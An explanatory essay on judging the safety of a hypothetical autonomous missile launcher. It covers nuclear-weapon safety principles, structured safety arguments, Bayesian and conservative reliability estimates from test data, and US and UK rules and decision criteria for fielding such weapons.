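- Inoperability: a part needed for detonation, called a weak link, is built to fail in a fire before the strong links do.
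- Independence: the weapon has several barriers, and no single cause should defeat them all.

The arithmetic is the same as for the launcher. If each of two strong links fails once in 1,000 accidents and they are independent, both fail once in a million. If 5% of one link's failures also disabled the other, both would fail about 50 times as often. Fire is the most likely shared cause, so the weak link is meant to leave the weapon unable to explode before the heat is great enough to defeat both strong links. Weaver warns that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the barriers are independent, which is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

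A panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the results for Congress in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990). The panel found "nothing magic" about figures like one in a million and considered it more important to be confident of actually meeting them. Sandia had developed the new design in 1972, but only 52% of the stockpile had it at the beginning of 1990. Some serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade.

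The panel also reported that faster computers had recently allowed three-dimensional simulations of accidents. These showed that the older two-dimensional simulations were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that the risk of accidental detonation was higher than experts had believed for some warheads. An assessor who relies on a simulator for the launcher should expect occasional surprises like this.

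Drell's panel held that a weapon must be shown to be safe, and that a lack of evidence that it is unsafe is not enough. It wanted red teams that excluded the weapon's developers and could take disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. The existing review groups were chaired by the service that used the weapon, and many members' careers depended on that service.

Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written for another congressional committee at about the same time, pointed out that the nuclear safety record had been perfect for 45 years. But the record would probably have been perfect even with a risk of one in 1,000 per accident. The panel's stricter rule is better for a weapon with no recorded failures. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, later judged that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the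 military had retired older weapons.

### A weapon that is meant to fire by itself

Engineers could apply most of this design to the launcher for when it is in transport, under repair or on standby. In those states, its missiles should be unable to fire unless the crew sends a coded signal through a switch that a short circuit can't operate.

Switching on automatic mode is equivalent to sending the arming signal, after which Walske's targets no longer apply. The mode weakens incompatibility more than any other principle. Arming a nuclear weapon requires a signal that occurs nowhere in nature and that only authorised people can send, whereas the launcher in automatic mode fires in response to a radar pattern that a damaged transport aircraft or an enemy decoy can produce. No coded switch can solve this, because the purpose of the mode is to fire without further human approval.

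Inoperability applies better to a launcher. The firing circuit could be designed to open by itself if the radar lost its calibration, the clock stopped or the interlock lost power. The enemy might then try to cause such a fault. If the launcher became inert during a raid, its owner might lose the airfield, a greater loss than one bomb made inert by a fire.

Weaver calls this conflict the "always/never" problem, because the weapon must always work when its owner wants it to and never otherwise. In the late 1950s the US Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads because it might make them less reliable. The worry was reasonable. If the invented launcher had three safeguards that each blocked one proper launch in 50, together they would block about 6% of proper launches. With 20 hostile aircraft a year, the launcher would fail to fire at about one. The owner should ask for both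 this figure and the figure for wrong engagements, since a developer can improve either one by making the other worse.

Walske's second target is also a useful model for writing requirements, because it assumes that the accident has already happened, so nobody has to estimate how often bombers crash. The launcher's owner could require that, if the computer orders a wrong launch, the interlock blocks it at least 999 times in 1,000. A second requirement could be that, if the interlock fails too, the launcher fires no more than two missiles. Testers can check the first requirement by sending the interlock about 3,000 wrong orders, all of which it must block. They should send many of those orders with the transponder silent, the airspace plan out of date and the radar jammed, since the computer is most likely to order a wrong launch in these conditions.

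## How much confidence a safety argument can carry

The owner of the hypothetical launcher may have trial results, simulations, an interlock and a limit on shots. Someone still has to show how these support the claim that the launcher fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft on no more than 2 in 10 million tracks. A safety argument does this by splitting the claim into sub-claims, attaching evidence to each, and stating the assumptions behind them, so that a reviewer can challenge one part at a time.

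### A short argument for the launcher

Suppose the developer argues that the computer orders a wrong launch on at most 2 in 10,000 tracks, and that the interlock lets through at most 1 in 1,000 wrong orders. Multiplying the two gives 2 in 10 million tracks. The table shows this invented argument, with an objection a reviewer might raise to each part.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection |
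|---|---|---|---|
| The computer orders a wrong launch on at most 2 in 10,000 tracks | 1,500 live tracks and 20,000 simulated ones without such an order | Simulated traffic and radar errors match those of a war | The live tracks alone allow 20 in 10,000 |
| The interlock lets through at most one wrong order in 1,000 | 3,000 wrong orders, all blocked | The computer's real mistakes would resemble these orders | Every aircraft in the tests had a working transponder |
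| No single cause defeats both | Tests that removed or corrupted each shared part | The list of shared parts is complete | Both use the same airspace plan |
| The launcher in the field is the one the testers examined | Software version records | Nobody changes the software without repeating the tests | The supplier plans an update next month |

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules for such arguments. They want the sub-claims to imply the main claim wherever possible, not just make it more plausible. The four sub-claims in the table don't yet imply it, because a short circuit could fire a missile without any order from the computer, and a crew member could fire one by mistake. The developer therefore needs a further claim, that a wrong launch can happen only in the ways the four sub-claims cover, and the evidence for it would come from the hazard analysis.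 Bloomfield and Rushby suggest leaving a visible placeholder in the argument until that evidence exists, so that nobody forgets the gap.

A "defeater" is an objection to a safety argument. A reviewer can undercut a sub-claim by showing that its evidence is too weak, as the transponder objection does. A reviewer can also rebut the sub-claim with evidence that it is false, such as a single test in which both safeguards failed for the same reason.

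One of their examples is a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The developer should therefore claim that the system handled N demands in a row without a failure and did not fail at any other time. A developer who ran ten test series and reported only the best could not truthfully claim this if any of the others included a failure.

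Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, A, with its probability if the claim is false, B:

(A − B) / (A + B)

The score is near zero for weak evidence and approaches 1 for strong evidence. A launcher that meets its target has a 99.97% chance of handling 1,500 tracks without a failure. For a launcher that fails on one track in 1,000, the chance is 22%, which gives a score of 0.64. For one that fails on one in 100,000, it is 98.5%, which gives a score of 0.007. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000, which is still 50 times the target.

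### What British defence rules ask for

Defence Standard 00-56 sets safety requirements for the Ministry of Defence's contractors. Its 2007 issue required a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument had to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. An argument that a launcher is safe at a quiet airfield would not meet these requirements if the army moved the launcher to the front line, because it would not cover that environment.

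The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) adds rules for AI. The ministry describes the document's first part as the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Implementing dependable AI in defence key directives from JSP 936*, the rules require project teams to include AI-specific risks in the wider safety case and to monitor performance continuously. They also require suppliers to provide assurance about their products, including where the data came from.

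A separate report on the accuracy of the launcher's neural network would therefore not be enough, because a single argument has to cover the network's errors, the interlock and the crew. The requirement on data would also help a reviewer check that the supplier kept the test recordings out of the training set.

The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) applies only to military aviation, but it describes a problem that also affects the launcher. AI differs from traditional software, especially in its low-level requirements and how engineers verify them. The authority accepts that these differences may create risks that are "difficult to quantify" in the system's safety case. It says it can't currently prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", meaning changes to the design of the system around the AI. One example is an interlock that doesn't depend on the neural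 network.

### What clean tests add to a prior

Bayesian updating can turn test results into a probability that the claim is true. The assessor starts with a prior distribution for the failure probability p, then multiplies the prior probability of each possible value of p by the chance that this value would have produced the results. For n independent tracks without a failure, that chance is (1 − p)^n. Rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

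The simplest prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this uniform prior, the chance that m more tracks will be clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,500 tracks without a wrong launch, the launcher has about a 50% chance of completing another 1,500 without one. It has a 3% chance of getting through the 50,000 tracks the fleet meets in a year without one. To reach the 99% chance that the owner wants, the testers would need almost 5 million tracks without a wrong launch.

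Littlewood and Strigini reached the same 50% result for hours of operation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts with no useful beliefs about a system, and it then runs for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. They concluded that testing alone cannot make anyone very confident of extremely high reliability, so an assessor who ends up that confident must have started with strong beliefs from some other source.

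A uniform prior is an extremely pessimistic belief about a launcher, even though it may seem neutral. It implies a 50% chance that the launcher fires at more than half of all friendly aircraft, and only a 2 in 10 million chance that it meets its safety target. An air force that held this belief would not test the launcher.

Another prior treats each tenfold range of p as equally likely, so that p is as likely to lie between one in 1,000 and one in 100 as between one in 10 million and one in a million. If p can range from one in 100 million to 1, the chance of a clean year after the same 1,500 tracks is 66% instead of 3%. The assessor's probability that the launcher meets its target rises from 16% before the trial to 28% after it. Both priors represent ignorance about p, and the trial is far too short to show which is more reasonable.

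### The worst prior that fits a belief

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend instead of choosing a complete prior. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the calculation uses the one that gives the worst answer. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in 2011.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the launcher has no fault that could cause a wrong launch, so that p is zero, and says nothing about the other 10%. The worst prior puts the whole 10% on a single value q, which is low enough for the launcher to have survived the tests and high enough to cause trouble later. The chance of m clean tracks after n clean ones is then

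(0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^(n + m)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^n)

The worst q is about one in 2,100 for the next 1,500 tracks and about one in 14,000 for the next 50,000. The table compares these results with those from the other two priors.

| Belief before 1,500 clean tracks | Chance that the next 1,500 are clean | Chance that the next 50,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of p equally likely | 50% | 3% |
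| Every factor of ten equally likely | 93% | 66% |
| 90% sure there is no fault, worst case | 97% | 91% |

Almost all of the 91% comes from the prior belief, which already put the worst case at about 90% before any tests. Raising the worst case to 99% would take about 170,000 clean tracks, compared with nearly 5 million under the uniform prior. Starting out 90% sure that there is no fault therefore reduces the testing needed by more than 4 million tracks, so a reviewer should examine that belief at least as closely as the test report.

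The belief is sometimes defensible. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply it to the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which may be simple enough to contain no faults. They don't extend it to self-driving cars, because machine learning software for such a complex task "cannot be expected to be fault-free".

The same reasoning applies to the launcher's neural network as to the car's. If it mislabels one test recording in 1,000, its developer already knows that it has faults. Dong and colleagues argue for claims about how often a learned component fails rather than claims that it never does. They point out that a network is perfectly robust only if it withstands every possible small disturbance to every input, which developers will very rarely achieve.

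The assessor could replace "no fault" with 90% confidence that p is below one in 10 million, and the chance of a clean year would still be about 91%. But it's hard to see what could justify that confidence in a learned component, since one in 10 million is half the target the argument is meant to establish. Believing that a design is fault-free is more reasonable for the interlock, if engineers can check every state of its small circuit.

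### What happens after a failure

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to any number of stated beliefs and any number of failures, but still assume that the tests are independent. They give an explicit formula for the worst-case chance that the next m demands will produce no failures.

Suppose an assessor wants a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will be failure-free. With a uniform prior, the system must first complete 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor keeps only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of the failure probability p, the worst case requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges. Details of the prior that nobody had consciously chosen therefore reduced the required testing by about nine-tenths.

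A single wrong firing in the trials can reduce the guaranteed chance of a clean year to zero. It shows that the launcher has a fault, so the assessor's 90% belief that it has none no longer counts. The assessor said nothing about the remaining 10%, so the worst case is a launcher that fails almost every time. This result is absurd for a launcher that has just handled 1,499 tracks correctly, but Salako and Muhammad defend it as a consequence of stating too little. The remedy is for the assessor to state at least two more beliefs before the trial, such as how likely it is, if there is a fault, that p is below one in a million and that p is below one in 10,000.

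Littlewood and Wright also showed in 1997 that, after a repair, keeping the old results and assuming the repair changed nothing can be more cautious than restarting the count at zero. With the uniform prior, one failure raises the total requirement in the example from 4,602 demands to 9,229. If the failure came on the hundredth demand, a developer who restarted the count would stop after about 4,700 demands in total.

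This may be unfair to a developer who has fixed the fault, but it is still a sensible check for the launcher. A repair to a neural network can fail or create a new fault, and the earlier failure is some evidence about the quality of the developer's work.

### When clean tests lower confidence

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor is only mostly sure of this. Its assessors wanted to show that p was at most one in 10,000, and they gave a 5% probability to failures tending to follow failures and another 5% to failures tending to alternate with successes.

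At first, tests without failures raised the assessors' worst-case confidence almost as much as if the tests had been independent. As more tests passed, confidence rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero, even though the software never failed. The decline came entirely from the possibility that failures cluster, and the possibility that they alternate with successes made no visible difference.

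A simplified example with invented probabilities shows why. Before testing the launcher, the assessor sees a 60% chance that it exactly meets its target of 2 failures in 10 million tracks, and a 35% chance that it fails on one track in 1,000, with each track independent. The assessor gives the remaining 5% to a hidden fault that has the same average rate of one in 1,000 but makes either every track in a test series fail or none of them. Such a fault might depend on a type of jamming that is either present or absent for the whole series. If the launcher has the hidden fault, the chance of a series without failures is 99.9%, however long the series is.

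| Clean tracks | Confidence that the launcher meets its target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1,500 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 92% |
| 1 million | 91% |
| 15 million | 37% |

The first 10,000 failure-free tracks almost rule out a bad launcher with independent failures, so confidence rises. After that, more testing mainly helps distinguish the good launcher from the one with a hidden fault. Even a launcher that exactly meets its target would rarely complete 15 million tracks without a failure, so such a result more likely means that the tests can't reveal its failures. The tracks may have been too easy, or the software that judges each result may not recognise a wrong launch.

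The classical 95% bound also requires fifteen million clean tracks to show that the launcher meets its target. An assessor who relied on that bound would accept the launcher at the point where the assessor in the example had become more doubtful than before the trials.

The fall towards zero is a worst case. It depends on the possibility that tests are perfectly dependent and on the belief that even a good launcher will eventually fail. In their companion paper, Salako and Zhao show that if the system may be free of faults, confidence stops rising but doesn't collapse. With a 90% belief in a fault-free system and a 5% belief in clustered failures, their formula gives a limit of about 95%, however many tests the system passes. Their model also links each test only to the one before it, so it doesn't cover seasonal faults or faults introduced by a software update.

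The danger is small at 1,500 tracks. It matters more for the very large simulated series that developers use to support claims of very low failure probabilities, because one simulator error can affect every run.

In some of the cases that Salako and Zhao studied, a system with isolated failures eventually justified more confidence than one with none, because the failures showed that the tests could detect them. Testers can check this without waiting for a real failure by secretly inserting wrong launch orders into the computer's output and confirming that the log records each one. They can also run an old version with a known fault through the full test series. If the series doesn't reveal the fault, its clean results for the new version are weak evidence of safety.

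### Doubt about the argument itself

Confidence in a low failure probability doesn't by itself make the expected number of failures low. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that p is at most y, and says nothing more. In the worst case, p equals y if the belief is right and equals 1 if it is wrong. The average failure probability is then

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

This bound comes from the 2011 work by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. With 95% confidence that the launcher meets its target, x is 0.05 and y is 2 in 10 million, so the bound is about 5%, or 2,500 wrong engagements a year. To bring the average down to the target by showing that p is at most one in 10 million, the assessor would need about 99.99999% confidence in that claim. Nobody could check such confidence against experience, because that would take a record of millions of similar arguments.

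A launcher that fired at every friendly aircraft would not have completed 1,500 test tracks without a wrong launch. If other evidence had given the assessor 95% confidence before those tests, the worst case after them is about 1.3 wrong launches in 100,000 tracks. That is far below 5%, but it is still over 60 times the target and would mean an average of about 0.6 wrong engagements a year.

The bound also shows that a weaker claim can be more useful than a stronger one when it is held with more confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets safety integrity level 3 in the standard IEC 61508, and 99% confident that it meets at least the less demanding level 2. For systems that act on demand, level 3 allows at most one failure in 1,000 demands and level 2 at most one in 100. The stronger claim guarantees an average failure probability no higher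 than about 10%, while the weaker one guarantees about 2%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg took a less extreme approach in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which used safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure if sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if unsound) × P(unsound)

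Suppose there is a 1% chance that the launcher's safety argument rests on a false assumption or a faulty step, and that in that case the launcher fails on one track in 1,000. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the probability of failure per track. That is fifty times the target, even if the launcher never fails when the argument is sound. More simulated tracks would not reduce this figure unless they revealed the mistake in the argument.

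One in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. The fleet makes about one wrong engagement a century if the argument is sound, and about one a week if it is unsound. The owner won't see anything close to the average rate of one every two years, and should plan for the small chance of several wrong engagements in the first month.

The 1% is an invented figure, and it may well be too low. Suppose a developer has written 20 earlier safety arguments and nobody has found a serious mistake in any of them. If the arguments were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a serious mistake would still be about 14%. Showing at the same confidence that the chance is below 1% would take 299 arguments with no serious mistakes, each checked thoroughly enough to find one. Experienced reviewers may have good reasons for a lower figure, but it would rest largely on judgment rather than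 measurement.

Reducing this part of the risk means either lowering the doubt about the argument or making the launcher less dangerous if the argument is wrong. If the launcher would then fail on one track in 1,000, the doubt would have to fall to one in 5,000 just to bring this part of the risk down to the whole target. An extra safeguard that blocks 99 of every 100 wrong launches would reduce the risk further, from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, provided that the mistake in the argument didn't also affect the safeguard. The best candidates are therefore safeguards that need very little argument to justify, such as a physical stop that keeps the launcher from pointing at the runway's approach path.

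### Confidence scores or recorded objections

Researchers disagree about whether to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. The simplest method is to multiply the confidence levels of the sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this if the sub-claims are independent and together imply the main claim. With four sub-claims at 95% each, confidence in the launcher's argument would be 81%. If the sub-claims may depend on each other, a cautious assessor can add the four 5% doubts and report at least 80% confidence.

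Under this rule, a worse argument can score higher. A developer who leaves out the sub-claim about shared causes raises the product from 81% to 86%. A developer who replaces one sub-claim at 99% with ten more detailed ones, each at 99%, lowers that part to 90%, even though the added detail gives reviewers more to check. The score is meaningful only if someone has confirmed that nothing is missing.

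More elaborate methods have similar trouble. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities, and five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, which leaves part of the belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway changed details in the inventors' published examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

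Suppose a method calculates the confidence in a safety argument by averaging the confidence in its sub-claims. If five sub-claims about a launcher have 99% confidence and the sixth, that the interlock works, has 0% because the interlock failed its test, the average is still 82.5%. A manager who saw only that number might approve a launcher with a broken safeguard.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, report that the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing the published calculations. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to decide whether to field a critical system. Their counterexamples don't prove that the methods are usually wrong, but one plausible example is very weak evidence that a method is sound, because its inventor can choose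 an example in which it works.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply with a method in which reviewers first check that the argument is sound and that someone has dealt with every known objection, and only then calculate confidence. The method uses Bayesian networks for single steps instead of the whole argument. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings such as "high" or "low", and use numbers to explore which doubts would matter most. Checking soundness first avoids the broken interlock problem, because a failed test would defeat the argument before anyone calculated a score. The method still depends on reviewers finding the important objections.

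*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a numerical method that divides the assessment of each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its example, a neural network that detects traffic cones for a car found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The method then adds uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the data. While the system is running, a violation of a safety threshold immediately lowers confidence in the claim, by more than ordinary Bayesian updating would.

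Keeping uncertainty visible in this way is useful, but the numbers can still mislead. The same formula applied to the launcher's 1,500 clean tracks gives a belief of 0.9987 and no disbelief, which looks close to certainty even though the expected failure probability is about one in 1,500, over 3,000 times the target. Reviewers must also judge how much uncertainty to add for poor data, so two reviewers who judge the data differently can't use the formula to settle their dispute.

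In eliminative argumentation, reviewers list every reason a claim could be false and try to rule out each one with evidence or further argument. The method's inventors proposed a score such as "18 out of 20", meaning that reviewers have resolved 18 of the 20 doubts they identified. The list of unresolved doubts is more useful than this score. The inventors don't treat the score as a probability, and nobody else should, because a developer can raise it by adding ten trivial doubts and resolving them all.

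Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety arguments and similar cases, six of them in defence. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used structured objections and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Some participants feared that managers would trust a number because engineers usually have good grounds for their numbers. One complained that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others didn't know how to choose the inputs or what a result of 0.82 would mean for a decision. An industrial argument can have about 500 elements, and one recent method needs at least three numbers for each, so somebody would have to choose and defend at least 1,500 numbers.

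The study's strongest evidence for structured objections comes from a participant whose organisation had already written several safety cases for its product. When the team first listed reasons to doubt its own argument, it found about 25 problems it had not noticed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. But participants pointed out that the method has no clear stopping point. A team can run out of time or imagination and still report that it has resolved every objection.

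The study doesn't show which approach predicts failures better. The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks, and at least 12 of the 13 critics of numerical methods had never used one on a real system. A better experiment would hide known mistakes in several safety arguments and give the arguments to different teams. Some teams would calculate scores, others would look for objections, and the researchers would count the mistakes each team found.

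For now, it makes sense to use objections to find the weak points and rough numbers to decide which ones matter. Suppose two objections to the launcher's argument remain unresolved. Reviewers think there is a 2% chance that the computer and the interlock share an undiscovered fault, which would make the launcher fail on one track in 100,000. They also think there is a 30% chance that the radar is slightly less accurate in snow than the developer claims, which would add one failure in 100 million tracks. Weighted by these chances, the shared fault adds 2 failures in 10 million tracks, which is the whole target, while the snow adds 3 in a billion. All these numbers are guesses, but the shared fault would still matter more if every one of them were wrong by a factor of two. The developer should work on the shared fault first, even though the reviewers think the snow problem is much more likely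 to be real.

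## Deciding whether to field the weapon and learning from its use

The decision-maker will receive a safety argument for the hypothetical launcher that still has some unresolved objections and no failure record to support it. They can reject the weapon, accept it with limits, or accept a few launchers first and watch what happens. In the United States, who decides depends partly on how the assessor described the weapon and its risk.

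### Who decides in the United States

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, sets up two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Each review needs the approval of all three of its reviewers. Among other things, they check that testing was realistic, that operators can understand the controls, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The directive sets no maximum failure probability. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the requirements, but not the legal review.

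The launcher would probably be exempt from both senior reviews. The directive exempts weapons that defend crewed bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as operators supervise them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption is sensible for a long-established weapon like the Phalanx gun, but it relies on supervision, and the launcher's crew may have only ten seconds to stop a wrong shot. An assessor shouldn't assume that anyone senior has reviewed a weapon in this category.

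At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed to handle, Military Times reported. The administration had just requested $55 billion for the group that develops such weapons, up from $225 million. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and expected it to change more often than in the past. The review steps and the exemption come from the 2023 version, so an assessor examining an approval should check which version applied when it was granted.

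Separate rules govern who may accept a safety risk. For risks rated under MIL-STD-882E, a programme manager can accept Low and Medium ones. Serious risks must go to a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and High risks to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the future users must also agree to any Serious or High risk. The Pentagon announced in November 2025 that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace programme executive officers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

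The launcher's tolerable rate was rated Medium risk per track, Serious per launcher-year and High per fleet-year. The choice of denominator therefore determines whether a programme manager can accept the risk alone or has to convince the service's top acquisition official.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. A weapon fails this review if, for example, nobody can direct it at a specific military target. Once the weapon is in use, commanders must make reasonable, good-faith judgements about each attack from the information they have or should have. As the Lieber Institute explains, the law does not require certainty or make them strictly liable for harm to civilians.

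The law therefore contains no figure that an assessor could compare with one in 5 million. It also does little to regulate friendly fire, since its targeting rules mainly protect civilians. A launcher that occasionally destroyed its own side's fighters could pass a legal review.

### Four decision rules for the same launcher

Suppose the owner has three options for its 50 sites: launchers in automatic mode, launchers whose crews approve each shot, or no launchers. Twenty hostile aircraft attack each year, and each one that gets through kills three people on average. The launchers stop 18 of the 20 in automatic mode but only 14 with crew approval, because crews are slower. A wrong engagement kills ten people on average.

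Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the safety argument is unsound. If it is unsound, the fleet in automatic mode makes 50 wrong engagements a year instead of one a century. With crew approval, the fleet makes one wrong engagement every ten years if the argument is sound and one a year if it isn't, because the computer then gives the crews bad information. All these figures are invented. The table shows the average number of deaths per year.

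| Option | If the argument is sound | If it is unsound | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode | 6.1 | 506 | 11.1 |
| Crew approval | 19 | 28 | 19.1 |
| No launchers | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the doubt about the safety argument is below about 2.6%, an owner who minimises expected harm picks automatic mode, which saves eight lives a year compared with crew approval. Above that, crew approval has the lower expected harm. The choice therefore depends on a number that nobody can measure well, since even 20 earlier safety arguments without a known serious mistake could not rule out a doubt of 14%.

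An owner who minimises the worst case picks crew approval, since 28 deaths is the smallest number in the "unsound" column. This rule doesn't require the owner to know how likely an unsound argument is, but it is difficult to decide which bad cases to include. Including a heavy air campaign would reverse the choice: if the enemy sent 1,000 aircraft in a year instead of 20, with the same shares getting through, 800 people would die in the worst case under automatic mode and 910 under crew approval.

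British safety law requires owners to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting any precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe the principle's three bands of risk in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Suppose an interlock costs $1 million a year for the fleet and blocks 99 of every 100 wrong launches in automatic mode. If it prevents about five deaths a year on average, it costs $200,000 per death prevented, so the owner has to buy it even if the launcher already seems to meet its target.

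A guard on a factory machine mostly costs money, but a safeguard on a weapon can also cause deaths. If the interlock wrongly blocks one proper launch in 50, more hostile aircraft get through and about one more person dies each year. That is worth accepting to prevent five deaths. But if the owner were certain that the argument was sound, the interlock would prevent one death every ten years and cause about one every year, so by the same principle, the owner should leave it out.

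The last rule is to field the weapon if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has given the best-known reasons to expect machines to pass that test eventually. A soldier who hesitates may die, so soldiers sometimes shoot when they are unsure, but a machine can hold fire because nobody is inside it. Fear and anger don't distort its judgement, and it can combine sensor data faster than a person can. Arkin limits this claim to future machines in narrow situations, and he doesn't expect them to be perfect.

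Air defence provides evidence on both sides. The crew of the *Vincennes* misreported what a correct display showed, while Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong. Arkin's point about self-preservation also applies poorly to the launcher, because holding fire may kill people on the airfield it protects.

In the invented case, the automatic launcher has a 99% chance of making a tenth as many wrong engagements as its crews, but the other 1% is bad enough that, on average, it makes nearly five times as many. "Safer than a human" can therefore mean either that the launcher is probably safer or that it makes fewer wrong engagements on average, and a developer will naturally prefer the first meaning. The crews' rate is also an assumption. Showing that they wrongly engage no more than one friendly or civilian track in 500,000 would take about 1.5 million such tracks without a wrong engagement.

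The choice between these rules depends on the owner's attitude to risk, so it can't be settled by calculation. The owner could reasonably compare the options by expected harm, taking the doubt into account, then refuse any whose worst case it could not survive politically or militarily. The assessor's job is to supply the whole table and show which entries would reverse the choice if they changed.

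### Prohibiting, grading or hurrying

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In its 2021 position, quoted by Blanchard and colleagues, it objects to unpredictable weapons notably because of their "indiscriminate effects". The launcher example suggests a further reason for such a ban, which is that it keeps the owner from choosing the figures used to judge the weapon. The owner gains from the weapon, and so has the most reason to be optimistic when picking the prior, the denominator and the amount of doubt. The passengers flying past have no say in these choices. Raising the doubt from 1% to 3% reverses the verdict on expected harm, and no passenger could prove that 3% was the better figure.

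Such a ban might not cover the launcher, because it stays in one place, attacks only aircraft and can fire only two missiles before a person has to approve more. For weapons outside the ban, the Red Cross wants limits on duration, area and scale, much like the launcher's operating limits.

Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, so someone still has to decide how much is enough. They add that a very unpredictable component may be acceptable if it can do almost no harm. They propose grading weapons by the likelihood and severity of harm, then setting thresholds for prohibition, conditional use and general acceptance. Their framework, adapted from climate policy, considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what can limit the damage.

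The paper's most useful addition is a separate judgement of the quality of the background knowledge behind an estimate, meaning its data, assumptions and expert agreement. An estimate of one in 5 million from 15 million realistic tracks would then count for more than the same estimate from a fault tree full of guesses. The weak point is that the thresholds also depend on "risk appetite". An air force under attack and an airline will accept different risks, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has defined the global community whose appetite should count.

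In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons agreed that government experts should develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years, Anews reported. The countries did not agree to negotiate a legally binding treaty, but the experts may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol.

The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum gives most weight to the harm that waiting can do. The version dated 5 November, described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), orders senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work. The correction mainly changed which lawyers are involved, dropping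 references to a deputy general counsel and sending completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

The department's press release on the September version, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives more of the rules, and the changes that Vincent lists don't affect them. Under these rules, officials should reuse relevant earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and give temporary or conditional approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. The release also says that the memorandum doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

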